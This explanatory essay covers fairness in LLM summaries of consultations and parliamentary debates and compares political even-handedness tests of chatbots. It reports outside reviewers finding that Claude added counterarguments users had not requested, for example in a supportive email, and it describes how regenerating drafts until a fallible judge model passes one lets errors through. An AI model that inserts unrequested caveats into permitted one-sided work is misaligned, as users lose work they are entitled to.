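The group of sixty shows that summaries with the same EC can divide space differently. Suppose the forty people who care about cost make four different points, ten people to each, while the fifteen who care about privacy share one point and the five who need access share another. A summary with one sentence per point has six sentences, and every comment matches exactly one of them. Each pₖ is 1/6, so EC is zero, and the split of four, one and one is also proportional. If all forty had made the same point about cost, three sentences would cover everybody. EC would again be zero, but each value would have a third of the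 space.

The two standards conflict when people in the minority have different needs. Suppose one of the five needs a ramp, another large print, another a quiet waiting room, and the other two something else again. If a six-sentence summary gives access one sentence, which is its proportional share, it mentions one need and omits four. Only one of the five finds their comment in it, and EC rises to about 0.05. Covering all five needs takes ten sentences, half of them about 8% of the group.

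No single sentence can cover many opinions that are rare in meaning, so a short summary of 1,000 comments has to omit most of them. Their gap of 0.03 to 0.04 violates equal coverage but may be compatible with proportional balance. By contrast, many members of the self-reported minority on tariffs probably share a position. If so, one sentence could cover them, and omitting it would be harder to justify. Showing majority bias in the proportional sense would still require comparing this group's share of the summary with its share of the participants.

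Fairness can also be measured by counting opinions rather than people. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) instructed raters to list the unique positive and negative opinions in a set of reviews and check what proportion of each the summary mentioned. An opinion held by one reviewer therefore counts as much as one held by seven.

Li and colleagues tested thirteen models from 2023 and 2024 on reviews, tweets and news articles, and found that most over-represented particular groups in each kind of text. On all five collections, sentences picked at random from the documents scored at least as well as every model on Equal Coverage. The measure probably makes random selection look better than it is, because a sentence copied from one review may match few of the others, and a summary that covers almost nobody covers every group about equally. Maximum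 equal approval avoids this problem by requiring approval to be high as well as equal, and a coverage rule needs a similar condition.

A system can also be fair over many summaries even if each one is unfair. Li and colleagues' second measure, Coverage Parity, checks whether a system's errors favour the same group every time. That matters to a company that summarises thousands of products, but a council that runs one consultation doesn't benefit from errors that would balance out over later ones.

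### Asking for counts before the summary

The standard prompt didn't include an instruction to balance opinions, so a better prompt might reduce the gap. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) borrowed the idea from psychology that people reason better about "30 out of 100" than about "30%" because the count makes clear which group the number refers to. They prompted models to think about opinions in terms of such frequencies, and the summaries became fairer, especially with larger models and stronger instructions to reason.

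The technique depends on the model's ability to count. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that its effect is less consistent in smaller models, which may struggle to work out reliably how often each view appears. An organiser who has already sorted the comments can count them with ordinary software and put the correct numbers in the prompt, though the model may still give the numbers too little weight when it writes.

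### The order of the opinions

In their list of contributions, Zhu and colleagues include sensitivity to the order of the opinions among the biases they found. But the test of order they report in an appendix covered only two models and found no meaningful sensitivity. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, published in September 2026, still cites the study as having demonstrated this bias.

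Two models are too few to show that all the others are unaffected by the order of comments. Order may also matter less here than in a choice between two options. When hundreds of short comments are in mixed order, each side appears throughout the list, so a model that favours early comments doesn't necessarily favour a side. A consultation that lists every organisation before the first private citizen would be a harder test. Parliamentary debates are also a harder test, and researchers have found effects of speaking order in them.

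### Can a model check that everyone is covered?

An organiser could have a judge model compare each comment with the finished summary and flag comments the summary misses. All the minority gaps that Zhu and colleagues report come from this kind of check. The gaps are predictions by their judge model, DeliberationJudge, and nobody asked the 1,000 participants whether the summaries represented them.

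General language models did this job poorly. Zhu and colleagues had several of them rate summaries that people had also rated, and the correlation with the human ratings was at most 0.4 on every measure. On representativeness, the better models reached 0.30 to 0.35, and giving GPT-5 five worked examples raised its correlation to 0.42. DeliberationJudge reached about 0.48 overall and 0.50 on representativeness.

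A correlation of 0.5 is still modest. If the scores followed a bell curve, a judge with that correlation would correctly pick which of two people felt better represented about two times in three, compared with half the time by guessing. Some of the error comes from the ratings themselves, since two people with the same opinion may use the scale differently.

The judge's errors matter less when its scores are averaged over many opinions, because random errors largely cancel. The tiny gaps for random groups suggest that they did. Averaging doesn't remove errors that specifically affect minorities. A judge that gives low scores to any unusually worded opinion, whatever the summary contains, would create a gap where none exists. One that fails to detect when an unusual point is missing would make a real gap look too small. Ratings from minority participants could rule out these errors, but the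 random groups can't, because each has about the same mix of opinions as the participants as a whole.

The judge was also less accurate on questions outside its training data. The researchers repeated the procedure with new participants on two such questions, banning mobile phones in schools and flexible working. The rank correlation with human ratings of representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20, which corresponds to about 56 correct comparisons in 100. The correlation for informativeness fell to 0.05. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, a much larger model, also did worse on the new questions. The tariff and AI questions were among the judge's training topics, so the reported gaps were measured where it is more accurate. A council using the judge on its own question should expect accuracy closer to the lower figures.

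The evidence is weak even for using DeliberationJudge to rank models. On the five models whose summaries people had rated, its ranking for representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking. Two unrelated rankings of five items agree at least that well 17.5% of the time.

Some organisers might prefer a check with a clearer right answer, such as whether the model correctly identified each comment as for or against. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, found that this can miss the loss of arguments altogether. They gave four models 1,260 public comments on a federal rule about which foods shops must stock to take part in SNAP, the American food-aid programme. All four were right about support or opposition 93% to 96% of the time, judged against 150 comments that the researchers had labelled. But they sorted the comments very differently:

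| Model | Correct on support or opposition | Average number of themes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.7% | 237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.5% | 232 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.3% | 162 |
| Mistral Medium | 95.6% | 137 |

The most accurate model used the fewest themes. The difference in accuracy is four or five comments out of 150, so it may be due to chance. Some of GPT-5.4's extra themes may also be the same argument under two names. Still, an agency choosing a model on accuracy alone would have picked the one that merged the most comments.

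Najera and colleagues suggest comparing several models and sending the comments on which they disagree to a person. This directs scarce human attention to the difficult cases, but it can't find an argument that all the models miss. When a human annotator reviewed 40 of the comments after seeing the models' labels, the revised labels often described a comment in a way that none of the models had. Giving the models a fixed list of 17 expert-written categories removed the deepest disagreements. The researchers think the list suppressed these disagreements rather than resolving them, since a comment that makes three arguments still gets one category.

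A developer can build any of these checks into code. For the group of sixty, a program could reject every draft in which the average score of the five who need access is more than 0.05 below everyone else's. The scores would still come from the judge, though, so a draft would pass if the judge counted "a service that works for everyone" as covering a request for a ramp.

Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose the judge wrongly passes one bad draft in ten, and the program keeps requesting drafts until one passes. If the model writes only bad drafts and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that one passes within twenty attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and any draft that passes does so because the judge made a mistake. An organiser working with five people can avoid this problem by showing them the draft and asking whether it includes their needs. If there are a thousand people,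 the organiser can ask a random sample from each group. Participants similarly rate the drafts themselves in the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for a group to vote on.

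## Telling the model to treat speakers equally, or changing the procedure

A parliamentary debate is harder to summarise evenly than a batch of short comments, because the transcript is long and the speeches come in a fixed order. In 2024, Liu and colleagues found that language models used information well when it was at the beginning or end of a long input, and much less well when it was in the middle. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) lists several explanations for this "lost in the middle" effect, most of which concern how models distribute attention. *The Cost of Context* (2026) attributes the effect to causal attention, which favours the start of a text, and position encoding, which favours the end. These mechanisms also cause order bias in short lists.

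If a summary of a debate neglects the middle of the text, it neglects the people who spoke there. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) measured how well summaries of European Parliament debates represented each speaker. They then compared two remedies, an instruction to treat speakers equally and a procedure fixed in code.

### Four ways to summarise a debate

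The researchers took 1,242 speeches from 50 debates held in 2005 and 2006. They used old debates because they needed each speech in its original language and in an official English translation, which the Parliament stopped publishing after that term. The five models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open ones, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Google's Gemma 3.

In the first condition, a model received the whole debate and wrote the summary in one step. The second condition only added an instruction to the prompt: "give equal attention to all speakers in your summary".

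In the third, a program sent the model one speech at a time. The model filled in a template with a headline, the issues raised, the speaker's positions, arguments and proposals, and two or three quotations. The program then passed all the completed templates to the model, which combined them into one summary. This is a form of hierarchical summarising, in which a model condenses parts of a text and then condenses the results.

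The fourth condition added a stage in between, in which the model wrote separate summaries of the issues, positions, arguments and proposals across all the speeches. It then combined these four summaries into one. An average debate had about 25 speeches, so this procedure takes about 30 requests to the model instead of one.

Giving each speaker equal attention is a form of balance, but it doesn't give parties equal space. A party with twice as many speakers as another should get twice as much of the summary.

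### Reconstructing each speech from the summary

Ordinary summary scores compare the whole summary with the whole source, so they can miss who said what. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave another model, Qwen3, the summary and a speaker's name, and asked it to reconstruct that speaker's contribution. They compared the result with the original speech using BERTScore, which matches words by meaning. If a summary leaves a speaker out, Qwen3 has nothing to reconstruct and the speaker scores zero.

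They illustrate the difference with a made-up debate about office spending, in which John wants more doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste of money and Ringo prefers pastries.

| Summary | Score for the whole text | Average score by speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's positions swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo omitted | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Faithful but reworded | 0.62 | 0.56 |

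The reworded summary scores lower than the two that get the debate wrong when each summary is scored as a whole. Scoring by speaker puts the reworded summary ahead, but only slightly, so small differences in these scores could be due to wording.

BERTScore has two parts, which the researchers use to tell omission from misrepresentation. Recall, R, measures how much of the original speech has a match in the reconstruction, so it falls when the summary leaves something out. Precision, P, measures how much of the reconstruction has a match in the speech, so it falls when the summary attributes something to a speaker that the speaker didn't say. The overall score combines them:

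F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

A summary that accurately reports one small part of a speech might have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.2, which gives 0.33.

The researchers give speakers whom the summary omits entirely a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, because nothing has been attributed to them, rightly or wrongly. Frequent omission can therefore hide misrepresentation. Suppose a summary omits half of a party's speakers and represents the other half with a precision of 0.6. The party's average precision is then 0.8, higher than that of a party whose speakers all appear with a precision of 0.7.

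The reconstruction step did well in two checks. Three experts checked Qwen3's reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% accurate and complete. When three other models reconstructed the same 147 speeches, the scores from any two models correlated at 0.74 or higher.

### What happened to speakers in the middle

The researchers fitted a curve to the scores for each model. If x is a speech's place in the debate, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and μ is the expected score, the curve for one-step summaries is

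log(μ/(1 − μ)) = β₀ + β₁x + β₂x²

The squared term allows the score to fall and then rise. For Claude Sonnet 4, the three estimates are −0.174, −4.410 and 3.311. The expected score is 0.46 at the start of a debate. Halfway through, the right-hand side is −0.174 − 2.205 + 0.828 = −1.551, so the expected score is 1/(1 + e^1.551), or 0.17. The other conditions add their own terms to the curve. The table shows the expected scores, calculated from the published estimates, for a speech at the start, middle and end of a debate.

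| Model | One step | One step with instruction | Speech by speech | Speech by speech, then by theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.32, 0.28, 0.24 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.41, 0.15, 0.19 | 0.44, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.39, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.34, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
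| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.11, 0.08, 0.16 | 0.17, 0.08, 0.55 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.12 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.28 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

With one-step summaries, the Claude models strongly favoured early speakers, and those at the end did only slightly better than those in the middle. Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured the end and ignored many speakers in the middle altogether. GPT-5's scores declined only mildly over the debate.

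Telling the models to treat speakers equally had no statistically significant effect on the pattern of speaking order in any model. It also lowered GPT-5's scores throughout the debate. In the middle of the debate, for example, they fell from 0.42 to 0.28. Perhaps a summary that has to mention everybody has less room to explain each person's position.

Cunningham and colleagues say both stepwise procedures reduced order bias, but their estimates support this only for the longer one. Going speech by speech made little difference to the Claude models and increased the advantage of the last speakers in Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Phi-4's jump to 0.55 may be exaggerated, since a fitted curve is least reliable at its ends. Adding the summaries by theme made the scores more even in all four models that had a marked order bias.

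Scores sometimes became more even with little improvement for speeches in the middle. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a speech in the middle gained 0.03 while one at the start lost 0.09. With Claude Sonnet 4, a speech in the middle gained 0.09, also at the expense of early speakers. Gemma 3's scores became almost perfectly even, but at around 0.09, so it represented everybody badly. GPT-5's ordinary one-step summaries scored higher at every position than any other model's theme-based summaries, so for most speakers the choice of model mattered more than the procedure.

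### Why the procedure missed language and party

When the model receives each speech separately, no speech is in the middle of a longer text. The program also decides how many speeches the model reads, so the model can't skip one at that stage. But the last step of the speech-by-speech procedure gives the model a list of templates, and it can again neglect the ones in the middle. Sorting the material by theme probably helps because each request contains less text, and the final request contains four summaries instead of 25 templates. The researchers did not test these explanations separately.

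A speaker's language and party affect the content of a speech, and having the model read the speech alone doesn't change that content. If the model understands a speech in Maltese poorly, it will fill in the template poorly, and no later step can restore what it missed. A model that tends to treat one party's arguments as more important can do so in every step.

The results fit this account, although the researchers show the sizes of the language and party gaps only in charts. They sorted languages by their number of Wikipedia articles, a rough guide to how much of each the models had seen in training. Summaries represented speakers of less common languages less faithfully, and the stepwise procedures generally didn't help. The effect of language was smaller than the effect of speaking order.

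Making the summaries from the official English transcripts did not remove the language gap either, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that translation may have lost some of the meaning, since the Parliament often translated a speech into a common language first and from there into others.

The scoring may also have contributed. The researchers always compared the English reconstruction with the speech in its original language, using a multilingual embedding model that may work less well for rare languages. A perfect summary of a Maltese speech could then score lower than one of an English speech. Comparing the reconstruction with the official translation as well would help separate these causes.

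After adjusting for speaking order, the researchers found that the Claude models represented left-of-centre speakers more fully than others. Phi-4 showed the same lean in its stepwise summaries, but its one-step summaries left out too many speakers for the researchers to compare parties. The lean appeared mainly in recall, so the researchers describe it as omission rather than misrepresentation. However, omitted speakers were given a precision of 1, which makes it less certain that misrepresentation wasn't involved. It also isn't clear that the models preferred left-wing views. Parties may differ in how they build their speeches, and a speech with one clear proposal is easier to condense than a series of complaints.

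### How omissions distort the balance of a debate

Leaving out several speakers on the same side can make a contested proposal look popular. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* by mapping the arguments for and against each provision under debate. Each provision starts with a strength of 0.5, which rises with supporting arguments and falls with opposing ones.

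Suppose three speakers support a provision, three oppose it, and each argument has a strength of 0.2. Three such arguments have a combined strength of 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The two sides cancel out and the provision stays at 0.5. If the summary drops two of the opponents, the provision's strength becomes

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.488 − 0.2) = 0.644

A reader of the summary would think that the provision had more support than opposition.

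The researchers found larger distortions than this in one-step summaries by two Claude models, Sonnet and the smaller Haiku. A provision calling for the EU to continue its programme for better regulation had a strength of 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's, which kept three arguments for it and one against. For 53% of the provisions in that debate, Sonnet's summary agreed with the transcript on which side was ahead. Haiku's agreed for 47%. In the other debate tested, the figures were 26% and 19%.

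These numbers are rough because Claude Haiku 4.5 mapped the arguments, and it was right on only 68% of examples labelled by experts. The experts agreed with one another on 77% of those examples. The particular provision is easier to check by reading, and there Haiku's summary did leave out most of the criticism.

### Does dividing the text help elsewhere?

Earlier results were mixed. *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 and found the same neglect of the middle. In one experiment, the models summarised seven scientific abstracts together, then did so again with the middle five replaced by unrelated ones. The summaries kept between 89% and 98% of their average score. Crude scoring partly explains this, but the content of the middle five evidently contributed little to the summaries.

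Ravaut and colleagues then collected 225 long documents whose important content began at least 1,200 words in. They had the models summarise blocks of up to 1,500 words and combine the results. This improved summaries of scientific papers but seemed to harm summaries of other documents, which included government reports, news and television scripts. With GPT-3.5, asking the model to "also pay attention to the middle section" worked better.

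Cunningham and colleagues argue that the division has to follow the structure of the material. Scientific papers have sections and debates have speeches, while a block of 1,500 words can end halfway through an argument. This is plausible. *ThreadSumm* (2026) describes a summariser for online discussions that also works in stages, and its omissions were spread throughout the source. But neither result shows that following the structure made the difference. Showing that would require cutting the same debates into arbitrary blocks and comparing the summaries from each method.

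The template also complicates the comparison. Only the stepwise conditions asked for issues, positions, arguments and proposals, so the researchers changed the instructions as well as the procedure. A one-step prompt that named each speaker and asked for the same four things would have been a stronger baseline than one with a single sentence about equal attention.

The result also comes from one parliament, where debates consist of separate speeches by named speakers. At a public meeting, people interrupt and answer each other, and a remark such as "I agree with her about the entrance" means little on its own. A program that separates the remarks would need to include some of what came before each one. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) describes a related technique that adds passages from the source to the intermediate summaries, so that a later step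 can recover details that an earlier one left out.

The researchers also did not compare the models with people, who might neglect the middle speeches too if they had to condense 25 into a page. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* tested nine models on six collections of posts, reviews and transcripts, and found that summaries written by people also scored low on fairness.

### Stronger instructions and newer models

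Other studies confirm that a brief appeal to fairness does little. In earlier work on opinion frequencies, Huang and colleagues measured how much the split of views in a summary differed from the split in the source, so lower scores are better. GPT-4o scored 28.4 with an ordinary prompt and 29.7 when the prompt also said "be fair with your output". More specific instructions worked somewhat better. GPT-4o-mini scored 30.2 when asked to think step by step, and 25.9 when also asked to count the opinions on each side.

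*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) compared four longer prompts for summarising political news from left-wing, centrist and right-wing publishers. The most consistent was a set of steps that told the model to identify the different viewpoints, represent them in proportion and cover every article. Detailed instructions can therefore change how a model divides a summary between political sides, which the single sentence in the parliamentary study did not do. But in all three model families, the fairness prompts led to summaries that mentioned a smaller share of the people, places and organisations in the articles.

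Their 13 open models also showed no significant order bias when the researchers changed which articles came first. The articles about each event totalled fewer than 5,000 words, so there was less text in the middle for a model to overlook. The fairness measures covered broad political leanings, and a summary can drop a particular author while keeping the same political balance. Order may matter more when a group's contributions are placed together. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites a study by Olabisi and Agrawal in which summaries of tweets sorted by dialect could favour whichever group came first.

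The best recent evidence on the middle of long texts comes from a question-answering test in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026). Li, Li and colleagues gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and moved that document to five different places. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.1 percentage points between the best and worst places, and that of the tiny Qwen3-1.7B varied by 6.8. DeepSeek-V4's varied by 2.7 points in English but 6.2 in Arabic. On multiple-choice questions, where they moved the correct answer between A and D, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. Order bias can depend on the language, so a test in English may miss bias that affects speakers of other languages.

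But covering 25 speakers fairly is harder than finding one answer. A model can find any speech when a question points to it and still leave that speech out of a summary. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) found that summaries of several videos still covered the middle ones less well than the first and last. Asking for longer summaries did not reliably help. On one set of videos, the gap nearly doubled when the requested length rose from two sentences per video to six, because most of the extra detail went to the videos at the start and end.

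Developers can also train the habit out of a model. *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) describes a method in which a model first answers a question from the one relevant document, then learns to give the same answer when that document is shuffled in among others. This removed the weakness in the middle for question answering, but users of commercial models cannot apply this method or PINE. They can still have a program send each speech to the model separately and then search the finished summary for every speaker's name. The search would find anyone the model left out, but a person would have to read the summary to check whether it reflects what each speaker meant.

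## Training a model to be politically even-handed

Few people who ask a chatbot about the death penalty will give it each side's arguments separately and check that the reply covers them all. The balance they get depends on the developer's training or system prompt. Anthropic and OpenAI both work on this, and the good results they report are the strongest argument for leaving the balancing to the model.

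### What Anthropic rewards

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines political even-handedness as treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The company wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no factual or moral consensus. It also wants Claude to be able to pass the Ideological Turing Test by making the best case for most viewpoints on request, in terms their supporters would recognise.

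When training Claude, Anthropic rewards responses that fit a set of written character traits. One is that nobody should be able to tell from Claude's answers whether it is conservative or liberal. Another is that Claude should acknowledge the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views.

Anthropic has used such traits in training since early 2024, well before the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", which Fortune describes as the background to the company's announcement. The system prompt on Claude.ai, the consumer service, repeats the principles. Anthropic says this can make a substantial difference but isn't foolproof. Businesses that build products on Claude can have it reflect their own values instead.

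### The same request from opposite sides

Anthropic tests the result by giving a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The company had reported results from a manual version of this test since February 2025, and it first published an automated version in November 2025. The automated version has 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes, reviews of evidence and questions about what the model would support.

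A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rates the responses on three criteria:

- Even-handedness, the main measure, is about whether both requests got helpful responses of similar depth, with similarly strong evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score poorly.
- Opposing perspectives covers whether a response acknowledges the other side, for example with a caveat or a counterargument.
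- Refusals are cases where the model declines to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic regards these four as similar. GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. Llama 4 also refused most often, in 9% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, so it failed on roughly 81 of the 1,350 pairs. The score doesn't show which side got the weaker response in those pairs. The failures would roughly cancel out across the test if each side got the weaker response about half the time, but if it was always the same side, the model would have a consistent lean.

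Later models scored higher. In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October, the company reported 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026). If the test still has 1,350 pairs, each of the three October models failed on about 14.

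A small outside test gives a little support to the newest figure. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from a machine-run news site, describes the test, which used the site's own prompt pairs and judge models from other companies. Qwen3.8-27B judged Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on all 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34, while Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each model even-handed on 35. With so few pairs, the true rates could be anywhere from 82% to 100%. The site also searched five Anthropic pages for the number of pairs, the grader and the margin of error behind the 99%, and found none of them.

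### What OpenAI counts as bias

OpenAI published its evaluation in October 2025, a month before Anthropic's. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. One of the five is neutral, one leans mildly left, one leans mildly right, and the other two lean left and right in emotionally charged language. GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, scored each answer for bias from 0 to 1, based on five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political language, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering the sides asymmetrically, and refusing without a good reason.

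Anthropic's main measure compares the help given to two users with opposing views, while OpenAI's compares each answer with a standard of objectivity. A model could pass one and fail the other. For example, if two users ask angry questions about immigration from opposite sides, the model might answer both in equally angry language, with arguments that are equally detailed and well supported. Anthropic's measure could rate the replies as even-handed, but OpenAI's grader should penalise both for escalation.

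OpenAI reports worst-case bias scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and says its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models. The grader was so strict that even OpenAI's own examples of objective answers scored above zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions caused little bias, while charged questions caused more, especially those from the left.

Some of the difference between left and right in that last comparison could come from the questions themselves, because OpenAI's liberal and conservative questions aren't matched as closely as paired prompts are. On family values, the charged liberal question attacks conservatives' motives for restricting women's rights, while its conservative counterpart asks why so many young women see children as a curse.

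OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. The rate for political questions must be higher, because "all responses" includes recipes and computer code. If politics made up 5.75% of ChatGPT's responses, which is its share of American conversations on Claude.ai, up to 0.17% of political responses would show bias, which would still be rare by OpenAI's measure.

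### Six chatbots and a 30-word limit

The Washington Post published a test with much less flattering results in June 2026. According to AInauten News' *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), the newspaper asked six models political questions that drew on research from Dartmouth and Stanford. It used the models' APIs (the connections that programmers use), with no personalisation and a limit of 30 words per answer. The Post then classified each answer by whether its arguments leaned left, right or both ways. Business Today gives the full breakdown for four of the models.

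| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides | Only right-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers. Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing social network Gab says it built on conservative principles, did so in 50%.

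GPT-5.5 gave one answer with only right-leaning arguments, which was about 3% of its total, so each model probably answered about 30 questions. If so, Claude's 43% and Grok's 40% differ by one answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini differ by about 22 answers, which is far too many to be due to chance.

In response to some of the questions, GPT-5.5 supported taxes on the wealthy and single-payer healthcare, and both it and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty. This pattern looks like a content preference. It isn't majority bias, since most Americans have supported the death penalty for decades, according to Gallup, and proportional balance would have given their view more space.

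Another question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. It is debatable whether leaving out that argument makes an answer biased. The Decoder points out that right-leaning positions on some of the topics conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a model that always gave both sides might have to treat established facts or basic rights as open questions. This may explain some of the answers that gave only left-leaning arguments, but it hardly applies to questions about tax rates.

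### How both results can be true

Paired prompts test what a model does for users who have already taken a side, while the Post's test measured what it volunteers when it answers a question itself. A model could write equally strong essays for and against the death penalty when asked for each, but mention only the arguments against when asked whether the country should keep it. That model would pass the paired-prompt test but count as one-sided in the Post's.

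The Post's measure is closer to Anthropic's second criterion, opposing perspectives, on which the models scored much lower. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its responses, the highest share of the six models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35%. Many of the prompts asked for a persuasive essay or a case for one side, so users often wanted a response without a counterargument. Still, these results show that a model can score around 95% for even-handedness while most of its responses don't acknowledge the other side.

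Grok's results also differed by measure. Grok 4 scored 96% on the paired prompts, but Grok 4.3 gave both sides in only 27% of its answers to the Post. Over the whole test, Grok 4.3 was about as balanced as Gemini, since in both models the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was seven points higher than the share with only right-leaning ones. But Grok's one-sided answers favored the left on some questions and the right on others, so someone who asked it a single question had almost a three-in-four chance of hearing only one side.

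The 30-word limit could also have contributed to the lean. It forces a model to leave almost everything out, and a longer answer might have added the other side in a second paragraph. Gemini's results show that two sides can fit, so the limit didn't force any model to be one-sided, but it may have turned a mild difference in emphasis into a complete omission. Asking the same questions without a limit would show how much of the lean it explains.

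The models and their settings also differed. The Post tested Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than the models that scored 99%. Anthropic's 2025 test of Claude used the Claude.ai system prompt, which contains instructions on neutrality and which API requests normally don't include. Anthropic tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt, and it acknowledges that such differences can affect the scores.

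### What a developer's own test can establish

A developer can run thousands of paired prompts before every release, so the test is good at detecting large asymmetries and showing whether a new version is worse than the last. It revealed a large asymmetry in Llama 4. Anthropic also published its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can repeat the test with another grader.

The choice of grader made some difference to the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Much of the two graders' agreement arises because most pairs pass. The six models scored 89.5% on average, and two graders who each passed that share at random would agree 0.895² + 0.105² = 81% of the time. The observed 92% is only about 11 points above that.

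Claude and GPT-5 applied different standards of balance when they graded responses using the same instructions. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded responses to 250 prompts. GPT-5's results differed most from Claude's for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses in which one merely said that the issue was complex and people disagreed, without doing what the user had asked. It also passed some pairs in which one side's case had clearly better arguments and evidence. Claude gave both kinds of pair a failing grade.

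The 2025 scores show little sign that Claude favours itself when grading, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated Gemini and Grok slightly above itself. A less obvious risk is that Anthropic chose the traits, trained Claude on them and wrote the grading instructions, so any flaw in its idea of balance may affect both the training and the test. A second grader using the same instructions may miss that flaw too. Judge models also have other weaknesses, especially with unusual views.

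Outside reviewers found problems that the headline score had not revealed. Anthropic asked three organisations to examine Claude, each with its own method. According to Financial Express, the Foundation for American Innovation found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 94%, was more likely to soften arguments for right-leaning positions. The other two groups, the Collective Intelligence Project and The Future of Free Speech, saw few refusals but found that Claude sometimes added caveats or counterarguments nobody had requested. For example, it might insert the other side's view in an email written to support a cause. Anthropic said it was working on these problems.

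The unwanted counterarguments suggest that the two measures conflict. A developer could raise a model's score on a test like the Post's by training it to mention both sides every time, but that training would make it worse at writing a campaign email, where the user is entitled to a one-sided argument. To handle both well, the model has to recognize which kind of request it has received, which a fixed rule about counterarguments can't do.

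Anthropic's test covers single replies to short prompts, mostly about American politics, so it could miss a lean that builds up over a long conversation or appears in another country. In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and her colleagues gave several widely used models a questionnaire that matched voters with candidates in the 2022 general election. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the most popular chatbots all tended to favour certain parties. Maximum equal approval also requires asking people on each side whether an answer includes their view fairly, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the Post did not do in their tests.

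### What people ask in practice

The Post's test let models answer in their own words, but people don't usually ask political questions through an API and demand 30-word answers. OpenAI had raised a similar objection in 2025 to multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass, which it said cover only a small part of everyday use.

People rarely ask Claude whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 American conversations from one week. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and users asked for advice on their vote in only 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations. They more often asked where candidates stood on an issue. Answers to those questions can also be lopsided, but the model has less reason to argue for one side.

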